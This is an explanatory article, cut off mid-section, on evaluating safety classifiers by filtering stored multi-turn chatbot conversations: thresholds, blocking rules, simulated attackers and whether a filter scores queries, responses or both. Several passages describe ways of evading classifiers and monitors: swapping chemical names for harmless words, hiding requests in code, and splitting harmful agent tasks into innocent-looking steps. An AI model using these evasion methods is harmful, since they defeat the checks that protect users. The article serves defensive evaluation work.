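# Filtering multi-turn AI conversations with safety classifiers after generation: thresholds, blocking rules and what an evaluation sees

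## What it means to filter a conversation after it has been generated

Post-hoc filtering estimates how safe a chatbot would be behind a content filter. An evaluator has a large language model hold whole conversations without a filter and stores every message. A second model then scores the stored messages for safety, and the evaluator marks the exchanges that a filter would have stopped. The evaluator doesn't regenerate any messages, and uses the unmarked exchanges to approximate what a user would have received.

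Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *DyMT-ESB*, used this method to study social bias. They generated conversations about 240 stereotypes with six chat models, then ran a safety classifier over the finished text. The classifier blocked a larger share as the conversations went on, but some of the turns it let through still contained biased responses. The reliability of a finding that harm survives the filter depends on the steps used to produce it.

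The basic unit in those steps is the turn, which is one user query and the model's response to it. A raw transcript records a conversation in which no external guard acted. The model's own safety training still affects that conversation, because chat models learn during training to decline some requests. These refusals appear in the raw transcript like any other response.

### The classifier and the harm judge

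A guardrail classifier is a model, separate from the chat model and often a language model itself, that scores a query or a response for safety. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of them. The fine-tuned model takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation as input, and its output starts with "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first word gives the score. Google's classifier in *ShieldGemma* (2024) works similarly. It answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a stated policy, and a formula turns the likelihoods of the two answers into a score between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score at or above which the evaluator flags a text.

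Such a classifier can check the query, the response, or both. Inan and colleagues treat these as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for help and the AI mostly supplies it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the agent advises stealing one from the zoo, which falls under criminal planning. A filter that checked only queries would pass that exchange. The opposite case, in which the user asks for something dangerous and the model declines, is at least as common in safety tests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, defines a query as harmful if it raises a potentially harmful topic or tries to elicit an unsafe response, but a response as harmful only if it delivers harmful information or advice. An evaluation that scores both queries and responses will therefore flag some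 turns in which the user received nothing harmful.

A refusal and a flag are different events, so they need separate records. Qwen3Guard outputs one line for whether a response is safe and another for whether it is a refusal. Hida and colleagues used the refusal line to count refusals and used ShieldGemma for filtering.

The harm judge is the separate model or person that decides whether a response is harmful. It is often a general-purpose language model prompted for the task. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) includes a set of such prompts. Each contains the request, then the response, and an instruction to give a judgment in a fixed format. Some begin by assigning the model the role of a senior AI safety evaluator.

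The judge that evaluates filtered responses has to be a different instrument from the safety classifier that filtered them. If the same classifier did both jobs at the same threshold, every response that passed the filter would count as harmless by definition, and the filter would appear perfect whatever the text contained. The judge may also have to measure something different. Hida and colleagues wanted to know whether a response endorsed or normalised a stereotype. ShieldGemma's policy categories do not match that definition, so they used GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, as the judge. Its labels agreed with the majority vote of three human annotators on 79 percent of a sample of 125 turns, which makes them usable but far from ground truth.

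Checking the filter against a judge can show two kinds of error. Delivered harm is a response that the judge labels harmful but the filter did not block. A false block is a harmless turn or conversation that the filter blocks.

### Generating first, marking afterwards

The procedure has two stages. In the generation stage, a script, a person or another language model supplies a user query, the chat model responds with the conversation so far as context, and this repeats until the conversation reaches its planned length. The evaluator saves the result as a raw transcript. The harm judge can label every response at this point because its labels do not depend on any filter.

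In the filtering stage, the classifier scores the stored queries and responses, and the evaluator flags each turn whose score reaches the threshold. Blocking a turn means counting it as not delivered in the evaluation. A block-propagation rule determines which turns to block after one is flagged. The turn-only rule blocks just the flagged turn, the carry-forward rule also blocks every later turn, and the whole-dialogue rule blocks the entire conversation. Hida and colleagues ran ShieldGemma on both messages of each turn, flagged the turn if either score was at least 0.5, and applied the carry-forward rule. They then reused their existing bias labels.

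A live guard acts during the conversation, so its blocks change what follows. *TRACE* (2026), a work on multi-turn attacks, describes a defence that checks each response with Llama Guard 3 and replaces any flagged response with a generic refusal. The user's next message then answers the refusal, and the chat model continues from a history that contains it. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) tested both live and post-hoc filtering in *HRGuard*. Their "Pregate" checks the accumulated user queries before each call to the chat model; if it triggers, the user gets a fixed refusal and the conversation ends. In the main experiments, their "Postgate" ran offline over stored transcripts with no further generation. Post-hoc filtering leaves later turns unchanged, so a transcript can contain a fourth query that replies to a third response a live guard might have kept from the user.

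### Why evaluators separate the stages

The simplest reason to filter conversations after generation is that the same transcripts can be reused. An evaluator who wants to compare three classifiers at five thresholds under three propagation rules has 45 configurations to test. Generating 1,000 new five-turn conversations for each configuration would take up to 225,000 responses from the chat model, while generating one set and reusing it takes 5,000. Each classifier scores the 10,000 stored messages once, for a total of 30,000 classifier calls, and the evaluator can then calculate the results for every threshold and rule from the saved scores.

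Evaluation software already supports judging conversations after they have been generated. Inspect, the framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run a test without scoring it and score the log later, with a different scorer if needed. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* recommends scoring separately while a scorer is being developed, to save time and inference costs.

*ShieldGemma* describes models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and suggests larger models for judging and smaller ones for online filtering, where delay and cost matter. An offline evaluator doesn't have these constraints and can use the largest model, so the evaluation may measure a slower filter than the one a service would run.

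Running filters over the same transcripts also makes comparisons between them fair. Chat models usually sample their words at random, so two runs from the same starting point diverge. If 20 percent of a system's conversations turn out harmful, the difference between the harmful rates observed in two separately generated batches of 240 conversations has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, even before filtering. If each filter gets its own batch, a difference of that size between filters could be due to chance. If both filters run over the same batch, the comparison is paired. Each conversation serves as its own control, and two identical filters get exactly the same result.

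Several recent evaluations compare safety filters by running them all on the same generated text. *AERIC* (2026), which presents a monitor that reads a chat model's internal states, replays competing guards over the same uninterrupted continuations, so that differences between text samples are not mistaken for differences between guards. *SpecGuard* (2026) gives every detection method the same ordered exchanges from 10,075 completed dialogues, and lists results copied from earlier publications separately because their inputs may differ. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) generate one output per prompt and pass it through every guardrail in turn. They work at Enkrypt AI, whose own guardrail is among the products compared. Using shared outputs ensures that no product got easier texts than another, but it does not remove that conflict of interest.

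In the HRGuard experiments, Tan and colleagues built 1,000 five-turn dialogues in which a user seeks either help with manipulating someone in a close relationship or protection from such manipulation. With the chat model DeepSeek-v4-flash and no filter, the judge found harmful assistance in 46.9 percent of the dialogues. The researchers then ran three general-purpose classifiers over the same transcripts and replaced each flagged turn with a fixed refusal. The rate fell to 29.6 percent with Llama Guard, 43.4 percent with Qwen3Guard and 45.2 percent with ShieldGemma. Because all three classifiers filtered the same conversations, the gap of more than 15 points between Llama Guard and ShieldGemma cannot come from differences in the dialogues.

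Even a paired comparison can show a difference that the filter didn't cause. In the same experiments, Tan and colleagues had the judge assess each final transcript afresh, including transcripts that the filter had left untouched. For the chat model Qwen2.5-7B, the share of victim-side dialogues with protective advice rose from 76.2 percent without the filter to 78.6 percent with Postgate, although the responses in both sets were identical, because the judge scored them differently the second time. Hida and colleagues avoided this problem by reusing the stored labels. That works when the evaluation only removes turns, but a conversation with new refusals written into it may need a new label.

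Pairing also doesn't show how typical the shared transcripts are, and anything peculiar about that one batch affects every filter in the comparison. Hida and colleagues did not rerun their full pipeline, and they say they do not claim that a second run would give the same dialogues or exactly the same bias rates.

Finally, filtering after generation shows how the chat model behaves without a guard. When a live guard blocks a query, nobody learns whether the model would have given harmful instructions or politely refused, and the block is useful only if the response would have been harmful. *AERIC* also needs the uninterrupted text, because one of its measures is the number of tokens (word fragments) that a user would have seen had the monitor not fired. Those tokens can be counted only if the model finishes its response.

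Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. The chat model Gemma-4-31B-IT responded to each version eight times, and a request counted as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 12 of the requests in their blunt form and 340 in their indirect form. Karne then set seven monitors so that each flagged 1 percent of 10,000 benign prompts. All seven caught refused requests more often than answered ones, at 1.1 to 6.4 times the rate. The gap was widest for Llama Guard 3, which, on the indirect versions, caught 26 percent of the requests the model refused and 4 percent of those it answered.

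The monitors were given only single requests, without responses, so the factors do not carry over directly to a filter that scores both sides of a conversation. Counting flags would still overstate such a filter's effect, because the count includes requests that the chat model would have declined anyway. An evaluator with the raw transcript can check the actual response and exclude those requests.

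### A running example

The following five-turn conversation and its numbers are invented. The classifier has scored each query and each response, and the evaluator uses the higher of the two scores as the turn's score. The last column shows the harm judge's verdict on the response alone.

| Turn | Query score | Response score | Turn score | Harm judge on the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | harmless |
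| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | harmless |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.62 | harmless |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | harmful |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | harmful |

*Invented example: classifier scores and harm verdicts for one five-turn conversation.*

A threshold of 0.5 flags turn 3 because of its query and turn 4 because of its response. Using the higher of each turn's two scores gives the same flags as the test Hida and colleagues applied, which flags a turn if either message reaches the threshold.

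To turn these two flags into a safety figure, the evaluator must decide how to produce the conversation, how much of it the classifier sees with each message, how to combine the scores, and which other turns a flag blocks. The evaluator must also set the threshold and define what counts as a failure and out of what total. Anyone applying the figure to a live service must also decide how far to trust turns that a real block might have changed.

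## Generating the unfiltered conversations

A filter can flag only what the raw transcripts contain, which depends on who plays the user and when the conversation stops. The evaluator decides both before choosing a threshold.

### Who writes the user's messages

A fixed script sends the same user messages in the same order, whatever the model replies. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, used one to test whether six chat models respond to signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse that a user mentions in passing. The user asks for everyday help, such as replying to a friend or working out a budget, and makes five remarks that together are worrying. The remarks arrive either all at turn 21 or one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the response expected by two mental health support workers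 in 59 percent of conversations when the remarks came together, and in 3 percent when they came one at a time. The user's words were the same apart from light edits to the combined message, so nothing else the user said can explain the gap.

A script also makes it easier to compare chat models behind a filter. If the classifier scores each query on its own, the query scores are the same for every chat model, so any difference in flags comes from the responses.

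The drawback is that a scripted user cannot react to the model's replies. To see how much this mattered, Peart and colleagues took 30 complete conversations, five per model, with 25 user turns each. A language model compared all 750 user turns with the replies before them and picked out 55 that seemed jarring or slightly odd. Peart reviewed those 55 and judged none jarring enough to affect the conversation. In one type of case, the model declined to plan a trip because of a worrying remark at turn 1. When the user later asked for the trip again without acknowledging the refusal, the model still answered coherently.

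This is somewhat reassuring for that script. But even with no serious problem found in 30 conversations, up to about 10 percent of the conversations the script produces could have one, and the reviewer was an author of the study. The study also used messages designed to draw predictable replies, such as "perfect, bit shorter though". A script that builds towards a harmful request depends more on the model replying as expected. Suppose the model refuses at turn 3, and the scripted turn 4 asks for more detail on a plan the model never gave. The classifier may still flag that query, and the evaluation then records a block that prevented no harm.

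Some user behaviour cannot be scripted. In the safeguarding study, when a model asked how the user was feeling, the scripted reply was about the task, so the transcripts cannot show where that question would have led. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that users of AI agents explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7 percent of multi-turn sessions. Nobody can write such corrections in advance, because they depend on what the model got wrong.

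A partly adapted script fixes the user's goal at each point, and a language model writes the messages. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) sets the same objectives at the same turns for every chat model, and a simulator words the messages to fit the chat model's replies. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) uses fixed text for the opening message and certain later ones, and a simulator writes the rest.

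In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the work further. One language model call notes what the last reply did, fixed rules choose the user's next move, and another call turns that move into a message. They chose this design because a free-form simulator could drift from the scenario or reveal facts too early. In a safety evaluation, the same design would let the evaluator check whether the user escalated because of the model's reply or because the simulator improvised.

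To simulate the user fully, the evaluator gives a language model a background and a goal and lets it write every user message. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner) this way. They told the simulated user which harmful behaviour to draw out and instructed it to keep pressing when the companion deflected, but they did not tell the companion about the test.

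The rate of unsafe behaviour depended heavily on which model played the user. On the same 130 settings, with the same three companion models, the judge found unsafe behaviour in 5.13 percent of conversations when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.65 percent when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini for their main experiments because it drew out the most failures. That is reasonable for a stress test, but the headline rates therefore apply to conversations with a skilled and persistent adversary. A filter run over the GPT-4o mini transcripts would have had little more than a quarter as many harmful conversations to catch.

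The choice of model may matter less when the simulated user is tightly specified. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents against manipulative users, gave two simulators the same personas, facts and sequences of tactics. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the attack success measure by a few points and left the ranking of three assistants unchanged. But the two simulators led to the same outcome on only 77 to 85 percent of individual tasks, so the choice of simulator still affected many of the conversations a filter would have to sort into harmful and harmless.

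Simulated users also write differently from real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 real conversations and had seven kinds of simulated user attempt the same tasks. Most of the simulated users revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102. These were ordinary tasks, so the numbers do not apply directly to simulated attackers. But a user who explains everything gives a classifier more evidence than one who types a few words, so a filter will probably look better when tested on the more explicit user's transcripts.

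An evaluation can use both scripted and simulated users. *PresenceBench* (2026) includes six three-turn scripts with identical user messages for all models, and six scenarios in which a simulator responds to the assistant. The scripts give a cleaner comparison between models, and the simulations show whether the result holds when the user responds to what the assistant says.

### When the conversation ends

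Many attack tests stop as soon as the attack works. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), an attacking model tries to get a harmful response from a chat model, and three judges score each reply. The run ends when the judges agree that the attack has succeeded, when the attacker refuses twice in a row, or after ten rounds. The attack succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. Those four conversations contain five rounds in total, instead of the 40 they would have had at a fixed length of ten. The other 11 all ran to ten rounds.

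That rule suits a test of whether a model can be jailbroken, and it saves money, but it skews the results when the evaluator later filters the transcripts. The classifier gets one or two chances to flag each conversation in which the model complied, and ten chances to flag each one in which it kept refusing. Under a whole-dialogue rule, the filter therefore looks worse at separating the two groups than it would if the conversations were equally long.

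Stopping a conversation early can also make a filter look more effective than it is. In the running example, the first harmful response comes at turn 4. If the run had stopped there, a threshold of 0.5 with the turn-only rule would have blocked the only harmful response in the transcript. The full conversation has a second harmful response at turn 5, which scores 0.48 and gets through. Over the full conversation, the same filter blocks only half of the harmful responses from the same model.

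Stopping at the first harmful response also requires a judge during generation. If the judge wrongly labels turn 2 harmful, the later turns are never generated, and a better judge cannot recover them. If every conversation runs to a fixed length instead, the evaluator can replace the judge and relabel every turn.

When conversations have a fixed length, the choice of length affects how many are unsafe. Liao and colleagues ran each of their 1,300 settings separately at 1, 3, 5 and 7 turns for ten companion models. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.80 percent at one turn to 19.71 percent at three, 25.08 percent at five and 28.14 percent at seven. They could have generated only the seven-turn conversations and truncated them to get the shorter ones, which would have taken 7 responses per setting instead of 16.

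The data allow a rough estimate of the unsafe rates if the seven-turn conversations had been cut to one or three turns. Of the seven-turn conversations, 28.14 percent were unsafe. Among those, 16.42 percent first became unsafe at turn 1, and 56.44 percent had done so by turn 3. These shares imply unsafe rates of about 4.6 percent at one turn and 15.9 percent at three. The separately generated one-turn and three-turn sets had higher rates, 9.80 and 19.71 percent.

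The companions probably behaved the same in the opening turns of short and long runs, since the published prompts do not include the conversation's length. The difference more likely comes from how the judge labelled the conversations. It labelled each one as a whole and had to quote at least one piece of evidence, not every unsafe response. In a long conversation, it could cite a blatant failure at turn 6 and leave out a milder one at turn 1. An evaluator who cuts long transcripts should therefore have the judge relabel the shortened versions, or label every response separately from the start.

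When each conversation length has its own set, chance differences between the sets get mixed up with the effect of length. For two of the ten models, the unsafe rate fell between five and seven turns, by 0.09 and 0.51 points. The rate could not fall if the shorter conversations were cut from the longer ones and labeled consistently, because a conversation that is unsafe by turn 5 is still unsafe at turn 7. For post-hoc filtering, one long set with a label on every response is usually better because it shows what follows each flag.

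Letting the simulated user decide when to leave is more natural but hard to do well. Liu and colleagues found that even a model trained on real users' messages did not reproduce the lengths of real conversations. They kept every simulation going until turn 4 and ended it after turn 10 at the latest. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) records natural endings, turn-limit endings and technical errors separately, so an analyst can tell whether the simulated user left or the run hit the limit.

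### When the simulated user fails

Language models with safety training often refuse to play an attacker. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of requests to write attacks. *ADVERSA* therefore uses a version of Llama 3.1 with further training on attack examples, but even this attacker refused three times, each time in a conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini faced no attack in those rounds, but they still counted towards the limit of ten, so Gemini looked more resistant than the test had shown.

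The paper describes this loss as three of ten possible attack turns, but its averages imply 41 rounds against Gemini, so the loss was about 7 percent. That is still enough to matter in a study with five conversations per model, where one more successful attack would have raised Gemini's failure rate from 20 to 40 percent.

An attacker model's refusals do more damage when they go undetected. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical safety, Claude Sonnet played the attacker and refused more often as the conversation went on. The software didn't check for refusals and passed them to the tested model as user messages. When Claude was also the tested model, this made the scores for turns 3 and 4 unusable, leaving only turn 2. A safety classifier would not flag such turns, because it would give low scores to both the polite refusal and the polite reply. The turns would lower the measured rate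 of harm and add easy harmless cases for the filter to pass.

Attacker models can also drift from their task. In early 30-turn runs, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker began to copy the friendly tone of the model it was attacking after about 15 turns, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking that model for its insights. A reader who took those transcripts at face value might conclude that long conversations become safer. Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten rounds and instructed the attacker not to mirror the other model's tone.

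Sometimes a filter that the evaluator did not install causes the failure. Liao and colleagues excluded 819 of 52,000 conversations from their results because Gemini's own safety filter cut off the simulated user. Losses were more common in longer runs, with 111 at one turn and 262 at seven. They are unlikely to be random, since a safety filter reacts to the most extreme messages. The effect is small in this case, as the average rate would have been about 29.6 percent if all 262 missing seven-turn conversations had been unsafe and about 27.6 percent if all had been safe. Other studies can report the same two bounds whenever they exclude conversations.

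A provider's filter can also act on the tested chat model, in which case the transcript is already filtered. Evaluators who use a hosted model need to check which filters the provider applies and log every response that ends early.

### Running every filter over the same text

Filters that check a response during generation can also be compared on the same stored text, as *AERIC* does. The chat model first writes its whole response without filtering, always choosing the most likely next token. Each competing filter then runs on the stored text from the beginning. ShieldGemma and another classifier, WildGuard, check it every eight tokens, a streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks it at every token, and the evaluator records where each filter first fires. If each filter had run on a fresh response, one might have fired earlier only because its response turned harmful earlier.

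Even when filters score the same text, other differences can affect the comparison. On 320 harmful requests to the chat model Qwen3-8B, AERIC's monitor fired within 64 tokens on 64 percent of responses, compared with 22 percent for ShieldGemma. Part of this gap may come from a more sensitive setting, because the monitor's threshold allowed it to fire on up to 10 percent of safe texts in a calibration set, while the other filters used their built-in decisions. The chat model also had a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation) to answer directly, without refusals or disclaimers. This produces plenty of harmful text to test on, but a model with ordinary instructions would produce a different mix of responses.

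AERIC replays single responses. In a longer conversation, a replay matches live use only up to the first block, because a real user would have reacted to the block. Replaying stored user messages to a different chat model causes a different problem, because those messages respond to the original model's replies and may not fit the new model's.

### What to store

Most of the later analysis is cheap if the log is complete and impossible if it is not.

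| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every query and response in full, in order | Running a new filter, with as much context as it needs |
| The chat model's system prompt | Telling a compliant model from one with instructions to comply |
| The simulated user's instructions, apart from its visible messages | Keeping hidden text about the attack out of the classifier's input |
| Model versions, dates, sampling settings and random seeds | Repeating the run as closely as the provider allows |
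| The chat model's refusals | Keeping the model's own caution separate from the filter's effect |
| The simulated user's refusals, technical errors and the reason each run ended | Excluding failed runs and reporting how many there were |
| Raw scores for each query and each response | Trying any threshold without running the classifier again |
| A matched set of harmless conversations | Measuring false blocks |

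*What to keep from the generation and scoring stages.*

A seed fixes the random choices a model makes while writing, but a hosted model can change between runs, so the stored text is the only dependable record of what the model wrote. When Peart and colleagues repeated part of their experiment, GPT-5.5 responded slightly more strongly to the same script than it had the first time. They could not rule out a change to the model or to the interface that served it.

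Raw scores matter because a yes-or-no label fixes the threshold permanently. In the running example, a log of labels at a threshold of 0.5 would show flags on turns 3 and 4. Someone reading that log could not tell that a threshold of 0.45 would also flag turn 5, or that a threshold of 0.6 would no longer flag turn 4.

The harmless conversations should come from the same simulator and system prompt as the harmful ones and be equally long. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless turns, independently of each other, will flag at least one turn in 10 percent of five-turn conversations, 18 percent of ten-turn conversations and 33 percent of twenty-turn conversations. If the harmless conversations are shorter than the harmful ones, the filter will appear to distinguish them better than it does. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) ruled out one set of conversations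 as a main comparison because of such a difference in length.

The conversations also need to be matched on topic. Peart and colleagues included a control version of their script with the five worrying remarks removed. They also recommend that future work include conversations in which the user makes mild remarks that don't form a worrying pattern, such as mentioning one late night. These conversations are a harder test for a filter than the control, because they share some vocabulary with the conversations it should catch.

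## Scoring user queries and model responses

The evaluator runs the guardrail classifier over the stored transcripts to score every query and response. The same message can get very different scores depending on how the evaluator reads the classifier's output, whether they enter the query and response separately or together, and how much of the conversation they include.

### From the classifier's output to a score

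A classifier built on a language model produces a probability for each word that could come next. For ShieldGemma, with its "Yes" or "No" answers, the simplest score is the share of "Yes" between the two:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If p(Yes) is 0.40 and p(No) is 0.35, other words share the remaining 0.25. The score leaves those words out, so it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35), or 0.53, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the message. An evaluator who used the raw probability of "Yes" would get a score of 0.40 and let the message pass at the same threshold.

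With this formula, the score is above 0.5 whenever "Yes" is more likely than "No". *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used that comparison for ShieldGemma when testing it against other classifiers on single prompts, and used the labels that the other classifiers wrote.

| Classifier | Output that Qi and colleagues read | Counts as unsafe if |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | "Yes" is more likely |
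| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Written label for the user's message | The label is "unsafe" |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | Written "yes" or "no" | The answer is "yes" |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Written label | The label is "unsafe" |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Written safety line | The line reads "Unsafe" |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Written risk code | The code is anything but the one for safe |

*Decision rules for six guardrail classifiers in DARWIN.*

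These rules all give a yes or no, so there is no threshold to vary. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guardrail classifiers on their labels alone, partly because some hosted services return only a label. They also saw no clear evidence that word probabilities are calibrated estimates of harm. A score of 0.8 may not mean an 80 percent chance that the text is unsafe, and 0.5 from one classifier may not match 0.5 from another. The scores are still useful for filtering if more harmful texts tend to get higher scores.

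Sometimes the classifier's output matches none of the expected labels. Qi and colleagues count such an output as an error whether the prompt was harmful or benign. That works for grading a classifier, but a filter has to pass or block the message. If 1 percent of 10,000 stored messages produce such output, the evaluator's default of passing or blocking applies to 100 messages, so the evaluation should report both the default and the count.

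When a classifier checks one kind of harm at a time, the evaluator normally takes the maximum score, because a text that breaks one rule is unsafe even if it complies with the rest. For example, a response that scores 0.10 for harassment, 0.55 for dangerous content, 0.05 for hate speech and 0.20 for sexual content gets an overall score of 0.55. The average, about 0.23, would hide the high score for dangerous content.

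Taking the maximum adds another chance of a false flag with every category. If each of four categories wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, the maximum flags 3.9 percent. At that rate, 33 percent of harmless five-turn conversations, with ten messages each, would have at least one false flag. Errors on the same text usually overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it still helps to leave out categories that are irrelevant to the evaluation. Llama Guard doesn't need a maximum because it takes the whole list of categories at once and gives a single answer.

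### Reducing three levels to two

Qwen3Guard labels messages as safe, controversial or unsafe. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, extracts the label from the classifier's text output by pattern matching. To use the label in a filter, the evaluator has to decide whether controversial messages count as flagged.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines content as controversial when its harmfulness may depend on the context or the application. To create the training labels, the Qwen team trained a stricter and a looser model, then labeled examples as controversial when the two models disagreed. This label, which sits between safe and unsafe, therefore covers borderline cases, which are not necessarily mild. Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe.

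The better mode depends on who labelled the test data. The report measures accuracy with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. On user prompts from ToxicChat, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has a stricter safety policy, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The choice mattered much less for responses, where the two modes were within 1.6 points of each other on six of the seven English benchmarks.

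The report's headline average for English prompts, 90.0, uses the better mode for each benchmark. The same results average 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone, slightly below the 87.0 of the strongest competing classifier. Someone running a filter can't switch modes after seeing the correct answers, so they should expect the single-mode averages.

Rewriting the classifier's prompt can remove the middle label without anyone noticing. Qi and colleagues gave Qwen3Guard a prompt that offered only "Safe" and "Unsafe", so it had to label controversial messages as one or the other. Their Qwen3Guard results match neither strict nor loose mode.

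Applying a threshold to the probabilities can also give a different result from using the most likely label. Suppose the classifier assigns 0.45 to safe, 0.30 to controversial and 0.25 to unsafe. The most likely label is safe, so the message passes in both modes if the evaluator uses the label. But strict mode counts both controversial and unsafe as flaggable, so their combined probability is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the message. Either method is reasonable, as long as the evaluator uses the same one throughout.

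### Scoring the query, the response or both

In the running example, the evaluator scored the user query and the model response in each turn and used the higher score. Scoring only one of them gives different flags for the same transcript.

| What the evaluator scores | Turns flagged at 0.5 | Turns flagged at 0.6 | Harmful responses flagged at 0.5 | Harmful responses flagged at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
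| Queries only | 3 | 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Responses only | 4 | none | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Higher of the two | 3 and 4 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

*Flags in the running example, by what the evaluator scores.*

When only responses are scored, a threshold of 0.5 flags turn 4 and a threshold of 0.6 flags nothing. Scoring the queries too adds a flag on turn 3, where the response was harmless. At 0.6, turn 3 is the only turn flagged, so the filter appears active even though it misses both harmful responses.

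Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, argue that a filter that reads only queries has a limit that better training can't remove. The same questions can lead to a safe conversation if the model's answers stay general, or to a harmful one if they supply the missing technical details. A query-only filter has to treat both conversations the same way, so it either blocks the safe one or lets the harmful one through.

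TurnGate is a monitor that reads the conversation so far, the new query and the response awaiting delivery, then decides whether to block. It was tested on conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. In 8,000 of them, an attacking model spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking questions. Another 8,000 had harmless goals in the same fields. For each attack, an automated check marked the first turn at which the conversation contained enough information to carry out the harmful goal.

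| Monitor | Reads responses | Harmless conversations never blocked | Harmful conversations not blocked in time | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, queries only | no | 64.8% | 41.2% | 0.516 |
| GPT-5.2, full exchange | yes | 82.6% | 78.7% | 0.288 |
| TurnGate | yes | 83.4% | 17.7% | 0.699 |

*Results from Shen and colleagues on held-out conversations. The combined score balances the harmless pass rate against how well the monitor timed its blocks, with partial credit for early ones.*

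TurnGate did better than the query-only monitor on both kinds of conversation, but access to the responses doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it could read the responses. Training also made a large difference, as a monitor built on the same base model as TurnGate, but with ordinary supervised training on individual turns, missed 73.8 percent of attacks. The main comparison has no version of TurnGate trained on queries alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the responses.

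The harmful conversations all came from successful attacks, so the results don't cover malicious questions that got harmless answers. A query-only filter should do worst on these cases, which are common in transcripts from models that refuse a lot. Regardless of these results, no query-only filter can separate two conversations with identical queries.

Scoring the response alone has the opposite weakness, since a response may make sense only next to its query. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that exploited this weakness in an earlier Anthropic system, which had one classifier for inputs and another that read only outputs. Attackers told the chat model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words, such as food flavourings, so the output looked innocent to the output classifier, which hadn't seen the instruction. Others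 got a request past the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through a block of code.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate query and response classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores each response together with its query. When harmless words are substituted for harmful ones, the query and the response can each look harmless alone, so even the higher of their two separate scores is low. A classifier that processes them together can detect what the substituted words mean.

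Human attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the earlier system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000, about half the rate. A vulnerability was high-risk if the attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The thresholds were chosen so that both systems refused ordinary conversations at the same rate.

These counts are small, so chance could explain the difference. At the earlier system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. A later system that combined two exchange classifiers had 5 in 569,000 queries. Together, the two newer systems had 7 in 795,000, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. Chance is a less likely explanation for that difference, although the target questions and the attackers' rewards had changed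 by then.

The two systems also differed in more than their input. The exchange classifier used a larger model to check responses than the earlier system did, which could account for part of the improvement, and it cost about 50 percent more to run. It guarded Claude Opus 4, while the earlier system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this last difference mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

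In post-hoc filtering, the query is already in the log, so scoring the query and response together takes no more classifier calls than scoring the response alone. Scoring them together is usually the best default for deciding whether to deliver a response. Separate query scores are still useful if the service under study would block queries before the chat model runs.

### How much of the conversation the classifier reads

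Even a complete exchange can look harmless without the turns before it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as tampering with audit records. A language model splits each task into about six steps that are meant to look ordinary. For example, one step writes a suspicious value to a file, and a later step uses the file without mentioning its contents.

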